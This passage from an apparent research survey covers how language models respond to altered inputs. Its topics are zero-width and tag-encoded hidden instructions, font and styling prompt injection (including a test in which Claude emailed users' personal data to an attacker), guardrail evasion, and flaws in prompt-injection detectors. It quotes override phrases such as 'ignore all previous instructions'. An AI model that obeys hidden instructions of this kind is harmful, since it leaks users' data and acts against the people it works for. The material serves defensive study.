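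| Zero-width characters | 65.7 → 47.7 | 66.3 → 56.7 | 1.3 → 0.0 |
| Deletion controls | 60.3 → 15.3 | 34.7 → 11.3 | 0.7 → 1.3 |
| Look-alike letters | 86.7 → 67.7 | 84.0 → 64.3 | 1.0 → 0.3 |

Look-alikes appear to be the mildest change, but the study made fewer edits with them than with the other changes. Only some characters have a look-alike, and the study calculated the percentage from those characters alone. The study also reports a confidence score derived from the probability of the model's answer. This score counts every wrong answer as −100, so it mostly repeats the correctness figures, and it falls below zero for GPT-4o.

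GPT-4o's result could mean that the model failed to understand the altered code, or that it detected the odd characters and answered "No" as a precaution. The researchers favour the second explanation and suspect a built-in safeguard, but they acknowledge that their design cannot tell which is right because the model could not explain its answers. The perfect score on unaltered code is also less informative than it looks. Every description in the study matched its code, so a program that always answered "Yes" would have achieved the same score.

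For a security tool, the effect of a shift towards "No" would depend on how the question is worded. An extra "No" is a false alarm if the question is "Is this code safe?" but a missed threat if it is "Does this code contain a vulnerability?" The study did not test vulnerability detection, so it does not show which way a scanner would err.

Some of these edits would stop the code from compiling, but the researchers argue that they could still help an attacker because a model may review code before anyone runs it. Copying the code from one application to another can then strip the invisible characters, so the developer runs a version that the model never reviewed.

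### Carrying a hidden message

Reverse CAPTCHA (Graves, March 2026) tests whether models decode and follow invisible instructions. An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and machines supposedly can't, whereas this test uses text that models may be able to read but people can't see. Each of its 30 trivia questions contains a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. A model that replies with only that answer has followed the instruction.

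The benchmark hides the instruction in two ways. The zero-width encoding uses two invisible characters as the binary digits 0 and 1, and represents each character of the instruction with eight of these digits. The tag encoding represents each character with one tag. A 12-character instruction therefore takes 96 zero-width characters or 12 tags.

Graves tested four hint levels. The first gave the model no hint. The second used the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) to name the invisible code points and tell the model that they encoded an instruction. The third added the full decoding rules. The fourth kept those rules but worded the hidden message as an open attack, telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. With two encodings at each level, plus a control with no hidden message, each question had nine versions, making 270 cases in total. Graves ran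 them on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and usually repeated each case three times, which produced 8,308 graded outputs.

The table shows how often each model followed the hidden instruction, as a percentage. The first two columns of figures average over both encodings, and the last two average over runs with and without the tool. All four average over the hint levels.

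| Model | Without code tool | With code tool | Zero-width | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 | 49.2 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 51.1 | 18.2 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 0.1 |

Access to the code tool made the largest difference. With it, a model can write a short program that converts the invisible characters back into letters, and models did this explicitly in most of the outputs that followed the hidden instruction. Without a hint, models followed the instruction in only 0 to 11% of cases with the tool, and in at most 1.1% without it. With both the tool and a hint, the rate reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

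The high figures therefore measure what a model can do when somebody tells it how. An attacker who controls only a web page or a document can't write the system prompt, so the no-hint results apply to that attacker. Graves also considers an attacker who can influence other parts of the prompt, such as a plug-in's description, and who could therefore supply the hint.

The two providers' models differed in which encoding they followed more often. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of the tag instructions. Claude Opus 4 followed 100% of the tag instructions and 48 to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suggests that the tokenizers represent the characters differently, but did not inspect them. The pattern rests on few models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with zero-width characters, unlike the other two Claude models, and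 GPT-4o-mini hardly ever followed instructions in either encoding. An attacker who doesn't know the model could include both encodings.

One reported finding probably comes from how Graves grouped the results. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 59.6% of the messages worded as attacks but only 43.7% of the harmless-sounding ones, and Graves suggests that the forceful wording may have made it more obedient. However, every attack message came with the full decoding rules, while a third of the harmless-sounding ones came with no hint at all. If each condition had the same number of outputs, Sonnet followed roughly 63% or more of the harmless-sounding messages that came with a hint, so the apparent increase disappears. GPT-5.2 followed 11.8% of the harmless-sounding messages and 6.1% of those worded as attacks, and the same correction widens that gap.

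A hidden message is a particular problem when a filter and the main model have different abilities. A small detector without a code tool may treat the hidden characters as noise and pass the text to an agent that can decode them. Graves tested each model separately, so the benchmark does not measure how often this would happen.

### Fonts and page styling

An attacker can also leave the characters alone and change how the page displays them. The simplest method is to make the text too small or too pale to see. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes a shared document that looked like a company's meeting policy but contained a 300-word instruction to ChatGPT in white, size-one text. A person is unlikely to see this text, but the model still receives it.

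A custom font can show the reader normal text that differs from the stored text. A font contains a table that assigns a glyph to each code point, and the glyph for "3" does not have to look like a 3. Years before chatbots read documents, *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) showed that such fonts in PDF files could mislead a plagiarism checker, three search engines and the software that assigns papers to reviewers at academic conferences.

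In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put instructions in PDFs and web pages using a font that displayed them as different text, then asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models to process the files. Some instructions were meant to add a corporate slogan to the answer, and others a political opinion. The slogan instructions succeeded 70% of the time in PDFs and 47% in web pages, while the political ones succeeded 63% and 20% of the time. The surrounding markup may have interfered in web pages. Repeating the instruction raised the success rate from 10% to as much as 50%, and instructions near the top of a document tended to work better than those at the bottom.

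In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had permission to send email from the user's account, and the chat history contained personal data. The hidden text was an instruction to email that data to the attacker. A direct request obtained people's names in 50% of 60 tests and their ages in 67%, but never a credit card or social security number. When the request was disguised as a routine task such as making a backup, the rates rose to 92% for names, 100% for ages, 30% for credit cards and 20% for social security numbers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the wording is decisive. Their regression does not support this, since only the sensitivity of the data had a statistically significant effect.

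The model received these instructions as ordinary text, so the success rates show how readily 2024 and 2025 models followed instructions they found in a document, which is a general weakness to prompt injection. The font kept the user from noticing the instructions. None of the 60 antivirus products tested flagged the fonts.

In December 2025, LayerX, a browser-security company, used a font for the opposite purpose, to show the user something that the model could not read. Its test page contained harmless fan fiction about a video game and a block of apparent gibberish. The styling shrank the fan fiction to one pixel and gave it the colour of the background. The font displayed the gibberish as readable instructions to run a command that would give an attacker control of the user's computer. LayerX then asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, whether the page was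 safe. None detected the threat, and many encouraged the user to follow the instructions. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) relates the method to ClickFix, a type of scam in which criminals persuade people to infect their own computers.

The test used a single page, and LayerX does not report how many times it asked each assistant. The result applies only to assistants that fetch a page's text without rendering it. An assistant that works from a picture of the page would receive the same instructions the user sees. The failure still follows from the design of the tested assistants, because they could not recover the instructions without examining the font.

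LayerX reported the problem to the vendors in mid-December. Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, is the only vendor to have fully addressed the problem. Google first gave the report high priority, then closed it in late January 2026, calling the scenario "overly reliant on social engineering" (manipulating a person instead of breaking into a system). Anthropic closed the report the day it arrived, citing its policy that social engineering is out of scope. OpenAI, xAI and the maker of the Dia browser also called the problem out of scope. Perplexity called the behaviour a known limitation of LLMs and compared the attack to a user following bad advice from any website.

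The vendors are right that the page can't do anything until a person types in the command. Their bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, mainly cover attacks that steal data or take actions without the user's consent. But in LayerX's scenario, the user was cautious enough to ask the assistant for a second opinion, and its answer removed the doubt. For a general chatbot, that may count as a wrong answer like any other, but if an operator uses the same model to screen web pages, the answer is a false negative, even though the attack relies on persuading the user.

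## Accidental changes in ordinary and interactive use

Inputs also change by accident in ordinary use. People mistype, paste text from other programs and ask the same question in different words, and software often reformats their text before the model receives it. A single accidental change is less likely than an attacker's edit to alter a verdict, but accidental changes are much more common.

### Where the changes come from

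The table lists the usual sources, with invented examples.

| Source | Example | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | "passwrod reset" | A misspelled word, usually split into several tokens |
| Dictation | "fishing email" for "phishing email" | A correctly spelled but different word |
| Copying and pasting | A sentence from a web page or PDF | Possibly zero-width characters, soft hyphens or unusual spaces that the user can't see |
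| Spacing and capitals | A doubled space, a message all in capitals | Different tokens for the same words |
| Edited templates | A developer changes "Answer:" to "ANSWER -" | A new layout around every input |
| Rewording | "Is this link safe?" or "Can I click on this?" | Different words for the same question |
| Other software | A ticket system shortens a message, or another model summarises it | A version that the user never saw |

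Dictation errors and shortened messages can change the meaning of a request, in which case a different answer may be correct. A typo affects only one request, but an edited template affects every later one, and the developer may have checked only a few examples before releasing the new template.

Changes made by other software are the hardest for a user to discover. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) examines how information silently disappears when a conversation passes between different model providers' interfaces. The losses include instructions the operator adds mid-conversation and settings that control how the model picks tokens. Of the ten mechanisms in the main tests, nine had a measured effect on the output. A lost instruction is more than a small change, but the user may see nothing unusual.

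### Layout and wording

Early chat models were very sensitive to the layout of a prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only the separators, spacing, capitals and list numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tried ten plausible layouts per task and found a median gap of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy between the best and the worst. The largest gap, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, in a search over 320 layouts. A layout that suited one model did not necessarily suit another. For two of the pairs of models compared, changing the layout turned a lead of at least two points into a deficit of at least two points about 14% of the time.

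Newer models are less affected by at least one change of this kind. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) rewrote 600 instructions as bullet points with the same content and gave both versions to 15 models. On average, the models kept 95.1% of their original score with the bullet points. Three of the weaker models kept 86.5 to 91.6%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing. These figures don't show how much models have improved since 2023, because Sclar and colleagues looked for the widest gap among many layouts, whereas Laban and colleagues averaged the results of a single alternative.

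Changing the words themselves still lowers accuracy. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two altered versions of three question sets. A language model made one version by replacing words with synonyms and the other by keeping the words but rearranging the sentences, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and rearrangement by 1.64. The gap between the two was smaller on a reading-comprehension test, where the score for overlap with the correct answer fell by 3.38 and 2.72 points respectively.

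The MMLU figure for synonyms probably overstates the effect of harmless rewording. In the paper's example, a question asks which approach expresses an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities". The researchers had told the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but here it replaced the established name of a theory with a phrase that a psychology student might not recognise. Synonyms did less damage in the reading test, where the researchers kept the exact words of the answer in the text.

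Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Much of this pattern comes from the smallest models, whose accuracy could not fall much because it was already near or below the 25% expected from guessing. All 18 models that started above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, whatever their size. On the other two question sets, larger models tended to lose less.

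*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports smaller losses on medical exam questions. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions for each type of change. The share of valid responses was 98 to 99% for the original questions, about 96% after word substitutions and 93 to 95% after rephrasing. In the study's worked example, a wrong diagnosis counts as invalid.

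The abstract makes the stronger claims that models often "break down" when sentences are reordered and that adversarial prompts can produce incorrect dosages. The results table shows only that rephrasing lowered scores by 1.4 to 3.1 points more than word substitution did, a difference of a few questions in a hundred. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which is listening to the body with one. Most of the study's other measures score an answer's similarity to the reference answer, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such scores can miss a negation.

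### Typos, spaces and tone in patient messages

Exam questions are edited more carefully than the messages people send to a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 208 patient messages and case summaries in nine ways that left the medical facts unchanged. They gave the originals and the altered versions to four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, and asked whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a resource such as a laboratory test.

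The researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted how often the answers changed between those runs, to allow for random variation. The table gives the remaining effect on the first question, in percentage points, for seven of the nine changes. The other two swapped or removed the patient's gender.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
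|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain wording, such as "maybe" | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording, such as "wow" | 12.9 | 5.9 |

The middle column counts changes in both directions. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage, but changes towards self-management rose by only 1 to 6.5 points, depending on the alteration. The effect also varied with the question. Extra spaces changed the advice on clinic visits by 0.9 points and had no significant effect on the advice about tests.

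The study has weaknesses that affect these numbers. Llama-3-8B, one of the four models tested, also wrote the uncertain and colourful versions and extracted the yes-or-no advice from all the answers. The tested models are also several generations old.

If human clinicians also respond to tone, the models' behaviour is less of a fault. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tested this by collecting answers to the same three questions from 36 medical students and four models, on 800 original and altered cases. The models' decisions changed more than the students' when the patient's gender or style of writing changed. However, no student saw two versions of the same case, so the comparison is between groups. The students also often disagreed with each other, even about unaltered cases.

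However, the students were more sensitive than the models to text that other software had rewritten. When they read a conversation or a summary produced by a language model instead of the original case, they recommended fewer resources and more self-management. A machine-written summary of an alert could affect an analyst in the same way, even if it does not affect the model that later classifies the alert.

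### Models that cope with heavy damage

Some models can read text that is far more damaged than anything an ordinary user would type. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, looked for a way to stop people from pasting online exam questions into a chatbot. They inserted a random invisible variation selector after every letter, space and punctuation mark, so that the word "the" takes six tokens.

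Inserting one invisible character after each visible one in a set of school maths problems lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy only from 94.4% to 88.5%, although the researchers had expected it to ruin the answers. With three invisible characters after each visible one, the model still solved 70.6%. Qwen3-30B was less robust, dropping from 95.6% to 57.5% with one inserted character and to 2.2% with three. Llama models could hardly solve the altered problems.

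The added characters caused most of the drop, rather than the splitting of words. When the researchers made every character a separate token without adding any characters, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.6% to 93.0% and Llama-3.1-70B from 93.6% to 88.3%. Small models lost much more, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%. This fits the large loss that Steger and colleagues measured when they gave a Llama model with about one billion parameters text split in unfamiliar ways.

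The models may succeed partly because they can write out text before answering. When Qwen3-30B ran without a separate reasoning step, and with one inserted character, it wrote out some version of the problem without the noise in 67.3% of its responses. It solved about half of those problems, compared with a third of the rest. Instructing it to remove the noise raised its accuracy in this mode from 43.4% to 66.0%. A filter that answers with a single word can't write out a clean version first, so robustness on maths problems may not carry over to it.

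Invisible characters also lowered accuracy more in longer texts. With a long passage of irrelevant background before each problem, Qwen3-30B solved the clean version as well as before, but its accuracy with one invisible character after each visible one fell from 57.5% to 22.3%. Emails and source files are often much longer than a school maths problem. However, copied text usually contains only a few stray characters, so accidental changes of this type are far milder than the one tested.

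### Why both findings can hold

A model can read badly damaged text and still change its medical advice because of an extra space. This is partly because the tasks differ. A maths problem has one correct answer, which a model can calculate once it has recovered the numbers, whereas whether a patient can manage at home is often a borderline judgement that a small change can easily reverse. The models also differ, as the gap between DeepSeek-Reasoner and the Llama models shows.

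Zhuo and colleagues report average accuracy, while Gourabathina and colleagues count individual changes of advice. Suppose a tool classifies 1,000 alerts and gets 900 right. After the template changes, it gets 40 of those wrong but corrects 40 of its earlier mistakes. Its accuracy is still 90%, although 80 verdicts have changed. If the 40 new mistakes are all missed attacks and the 40 corrections are all former false alarms, the tool is more dangerous even though its average accuracy is the same.

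Similarly, Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on the three questions about the patient messages did not change, but the models more often withheld care that patients needed. Average accuracy can hide flips even when it falls. DeepSeek-Reasoner's loss of 5.9 points means that at least 5.9% of the problems went from right to wrong, and the share is higher if any went from wrong to right.

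### Why conversation raises the stakes

A user normally sees a model's answer to only one version of a question, whereas a researcher can compare answers to two. Someone who types "is this atachment safe" never finds out that the correctly spelled question would have produced a different verdict, so they have no reason to suspect a problem or report one to the developer.

Users who do ask again often have a reason to prefer one of the answers. Suppose an alert comes from a real attack, and the assistant wrongly calls it harmless for 10% of possible wordings. An analyst who expects a false alarm and asks in up to three different ways, stopping at the first "harmless", has a chance of

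1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,

or about 27%, of getting the wrong answer. (The calculation assumes that the three answers are independent. Answers about the same alert will tend to agree, which lowers the figure.) The analyst isn't trying to deceive the tool, but the effect resembles a weak version of an attacker's search.

Errors can also persist from one turn to the next, because the model receives its own earlier answers as part of the input. Laban and colleagues measured this by splitting instructions into pieces. One of their maths problems asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take before the boy is ready, then supplies one fact per turn until the model has all the information in the original problem. Another language model played the user, and the study simulated more than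 200,000 conversations.

Scores fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces across several messages, and every model did worse. The bullet-point version put the same pieces in a single message and kept 95.1% of the score, so the new wording accounts for little of the loss. Scores in the better runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did no better than the rest.

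Several causes appeared in the transcripts. Models tended to attempt a full answer before they had all the facts and to fill the gaps with assumptions. They then relied on these attempts even after new information contradicted them. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected those in the middle. Even when the models always chose the most probable token, a gap of about 30 points remained between good and bad runs.

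Repeating the facts helped somewhat. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the six tasks.

| How the user supplied the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Bullet points in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

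Even after a complete restatement at the end, both models scored well below their single-message results. This suggests that the earlier turns still influenced the answer.

The experiment tests more than a small change in wording, because the model lacks information in the early turns and a good assistant would ask for it. The simulated users were also more orderly than real people, so Laban and colleagues suspect that the loss in real use is larger. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

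Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models that answer questions using retrieved documents. The gap between good and bad runs widened by 5.1 to 7.8 points for all ten, while the best results changed little. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' follow-up questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this drop is weaker evidence about conversation itself.

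In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% of their score when maths problems arrived in pieces, but additional training recovered 75 to 100% of that loss.

There is less evidence that conversation makes a model more sensitive to typos and spacing. Gourabathina and colleagues say that it does, and MIT News repeats the claim. But in the researchers' test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, small changes lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in a conversation of several turns and by 7.5 points when the model received the case as a single text. Conversation appears to harm performance by carrying errors forward, whatever caused them.

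### Fifty questions about one alert

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a security analyst investigates an alert about an employee's account. Someone logged in from an unfamiliar country at night, then created a rule that forwards the employee's mail to an outside address. The analyst asks an assistant 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a network address belongs to the company or whether a script is malicious. For each question, there is a 2% chance that an accidental detail, such as a typo or a pasted invisible character, changes the answer.

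If the 50 queries are independent, the chance that none of the verdicts changes is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one changed verdict is therefore

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or about 64%. The expected number of changed verdicts is one. A tool that is 98% stable per question will thus alter something in most investigations of this length.

Real queries are not fully independent. If the changes all had the same cause, such as an edited template, they might occur together. In the extreme case, 2% of investigations would have 50 changed verdicts and the rest would have none.

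The calculation also treats each question as a separate request. Suppose the analyst asks everything in one conversation, and the third answer wrongly states that the log-in came from the company's own network. That statement is now part of the input for the remaining 47 questions. When the analyst asks whether the employee could have created the forwarding rule, the assistant may answer as if the employee had logged in. The analyst, having read the same answer, may stop asking about the log-in.

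If the change leads the assistant to call a harmless script malicious, the analyst loses some time, but the opposite error may lead the analyst to close the alert. Before closing it, the analyst could open a new conversation, put all the established facts into one message and ask again whether the script is malicious. A different verdict would show that the first was unstable, although the difference could also come from run-to-run noise, the variation between answers to identical inputs.

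## Prompt filters, content moderation and email screening

A filter classifies each message once, whereas a chatbot user who doubts an answer can ask again. Usually nobody reviews the filter's decision unless it blocks something. An attack that the filter misses reaches the model or person it should protect, and a harmless request that it blocks goes unanswered.

### Two readers of the same text

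A prompt filter scores a copy of the input, and if it classifies the copy as harmless, the software forwards the original text to the main model. The filter and the main model interpret the text separately, so an attack gets through if the filter classifies it as harmless but the main model still interprets it as the attacker intended.

A prompt filter often differs a good deal from the model it protects, because it has to run quickly and use little compute. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes several designs. Some filters compare the text with a list of suspicious patterns. Others are small classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Classifiers detect reworded attacks better than pattern lists do, but they also flag many legitimate questions about attacks.

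In April 2025, Hackett, Birch and colleagues reported in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that altered prompts could evade the tested versions of six guardrails, in some cases 100% of the time. They point out that a guardrail trained on different data from the main model may fail to recognise an altered attack that the main model can read. A guardrail may also accept less text than the main model. One detector that Shire and Kim trained for PIDS-Bench reads at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, so it would miss an instruction further down a long document unless the operator fed it the document in pieces.

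A person usually reads the text that gets past content moderation or email screening, so attackers can use text that no model reads correctly as long as people can. In an attack on a chatbot, the main model must understand the text, but people need not be able to see it.

### What a high F1 leaves out

Studies of prompt-injection detectors usually report a single number called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that are really attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

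F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, and low precision or recall reduces the score. The invented tool in the first section caught 90 of 100 threats and wrongly flagged 18 harmless inputs. Its precision was 90/108, or 0.83, and its recall was 0.90, which gives an F1 of 0.87. F1 does not count the harmless inputs that the tool correctly passed. If a test contains few harmless inputs that resemble attacks, a detector can block most of them and still have a high F1.

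Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure this kind of error alongside missed attacks. It contains 40,479 different prompts, and they published a checksum for each file so that anyone can verify that the tests have not changed. They tested seven detectors, three of which they trained themselves: a simple model that counts words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. The other four were existing models. Two of these, from ProtectAI and deepset, specialise in prompt injection, while Shire and Kim class Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B as general safety tools.

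The ordinary test has 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks, from the same sources as the training data. A separate set has 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks because they discuss topics such as security or system prompts. Three public collections of instructions and conversations supplied 872 of these, and the researchers wrote the other 600 to be especially confusing. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5, except for the two general tools, which used their default settings.

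| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Public harmless prompts blocked (%) | Specially written harmless prompts blocked (%) | Disguised attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 0.966 | 46.2 | 33.2 | 97 |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 99 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4 | 48.1 | 99 |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3 | 41.0 | 91 |
| DeBERTa-PI (deepset) | 0.804 | 82.5 | 77.3 | 97 |
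| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2 | 22.3 | 32 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7 | 9.7 | 48 |

DeBERTa-v3 had the highest F1 but blocked almost a third of the harmless prompts from public collections. Mislabelled prompts can't explain this. The first author rechecked a sample of 200 prompts from the full harmless set and found only three that were not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who did not know the original labels, agreed on 199 of the 200.

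Changing the threshold does not solve the problem either. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds for the three detectors they had trained. In all five training runs, no detector reached an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test while keeping its false-positive rate on the public harmless prompts at or below 10%. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rates, averaged over the five runs, were 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-count model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

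In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of all the harmless look-alikes a score of 0.9 or higher. These confident mistakes are far from the borderline cases in which a stray space or typo might change the verdict.

Shire and Kim did not run this search on the four finished detectors, so the result does not show that every detector has the problem equally. ProtectAI's model blocked only 8.3% of the public prompts, which is within the limit, but it missed 14% of the attacks in the ordinary test. With a much lower threshold, its F1 rose to 0.929, but the share of all harmless look-alikes it blocked also rose, from 21.6% to 32.2%. The F1 comparison also favours the three trained detectors, because they had learned from similar prompts.

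The two general tools blocked fewer of the look-alikes overall than the other five detectors, and Shire and Kim suspect that specialised training on injections causes over-blocking. The evidence for this is weak. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard caught fewer than half of the attacks in the ordinary test, so their false-positive rates may be low partly because they flag few prompts of any kind.

### Suspicious words and extra training

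The words that raise the word-count model's score can be inspected directly. They include "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden", which also appear in harmless questions about security. A request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky scored 0.717, and a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks scored 0.850. Fixed keyword rules did even worse, flagging 22.9% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks but only 3.5% of the real attacks in the ordinary test.

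Shire and Kim can't inspect the two small language models in the same way, but the models' errors suggest similar shortcuts. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 59.1% of the harmless public prompts that contained explicit instructions, such as a request to act as a particular character, and 24.7% of those that did not.

The usual remedy is to add harmless look-alikes to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 they had written themselves and retrained both language models. DeBERTa-v3 then blocked 0.1% of the specially written test prompts, down from 48.1%, but still blocked 31.0% of the public ones, compared with 31.4% before. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the specially written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones, though the drop on the public prompts was not statistically reliable across the five runs. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no systematic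 difference.

A developer who writes both the training examples and the test examples could therefore conclude that the problem is solved even though users would hardly notice an improvement. Extra training examples that resemble the public prompts might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

### Disguised attacks and unfamiliar formats

PIDS-Bench includes 405 attacks that disguise text by replacing letters with digits, as in "1gn0re", or by using look-alike letters or zero-width characters. The three trained detectors caught 97 to 99% of these attacks. Shire and Kim report only the combined figure, so their results do not show how well any detector catches look-alike letters or zero-width characters separately. The high figures apply to familiar tricks, because the training data contained all three types of disguise and the study's attacker cannot adapt to the detector's answers.

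The models from ProtectAI and deepset, which were not trained on this data, caught 91% and 97% of the disguised attacks, slightly more than the 86% and 94% they caught in the ordinary test. The odd characters may have made the detectors more likely to flag them, or these 405 attacks may have been easy to recognise even before they were altered. The study does not report the verdicts on the same attacks before alteration, which are needed to test these explanations and to calculate the attack success rate as this report defines it.

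Reformatting had a larger effect, mainly on harmless prompts. The researchers took 333 harmless look-alikes and reformatted each in three ways. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 71.9% of them when they were wrapped in JSON (a data-exchange format), 79.6% when they were surrounded by unrelated text, and 91.8% when they followed an opening that resembled a system prompt. Before any reformatting, it had blocked 38.3% of the full set of look-alikes. The added opening might change what a prompt seems to ask for, and no independent annotator checked that the prompts kept their meaning. But AI agents routinely receive data from tools wrapped in JSON, so an operator could cause many of these false positives by accident.

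Unfamiliar subjects led to both missed attacks and blocked harmless prompts. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about computer code, compared with more than 99% in medicine, law and finance. It also blocked 25.4% of harmless legal prompts, although this rate varied widely between training runs. The word-count model blocked a similar share of harmless legal prompts but caught 91.6% of attacks in prompts about code. An average over all four subjects would hide these differences.

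Other studies have found detectors that depend on familiar wording or data. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that 28% of the most important features in malicious-prompt classifiers were shortcuts that depended on the datasets used. PromptGuard 2, Llama Guard and LLMs acting as judges detected only 7 to 37% of indirect attacks on AI agents. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that detectors for web agents could often identify explicit instructions but largely failed on attacks without them.

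The PIDS-Bench figures do not estimate how often a detector errs in everyday use, because Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts. On the harmless prompts in the ordinary test, DeBERTa-v3 had a false-positive rate of only 1.2%. The difficult prompts are all single messages in English, so the results do not cover other languages or attacks spread over a conversation.

Even that rate would be too high for many services. Shire and Kim calculate that if one input in 1,000 is an attack, only 7% of DeBERTa-v3's alerts would be correct. *PromptShield* (2025) therefore compares detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that setting, the best earlier model caught 9% of attacks and PromptShield's own detector caught 65%. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 39% of its alerts would be correct.

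### Harmful messages that people can still read

Moderation tools often disagree even about unaltered text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard's kappa was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, two other moderation models.

Moderation tools disagree partly because they look for different things. One study examined 257,210 sentences that had passed all of a set of filters for training data. Over two thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and how people are represented. A test of small changes should therefore compare a tool's verdict on the changed text with the same tool's verdict on the original.

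*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Chinese, in which a writer can disguise a character by spelling out its parts. For example, 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or カロ if the writer uses similar-looking Japanese letters. People notice the change but can usually tell which character was meant. Two annotators saw 572 altered characters without context and identified the original 99% of the time.

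The researchers gave original and altered messages to 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to label a message as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context. Over 176,916 comparisons, the share of harmful messages that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points when the messages were altered, and the share of other messages that they wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7 points. Accuracy over the four labels fell by 5.0 points.

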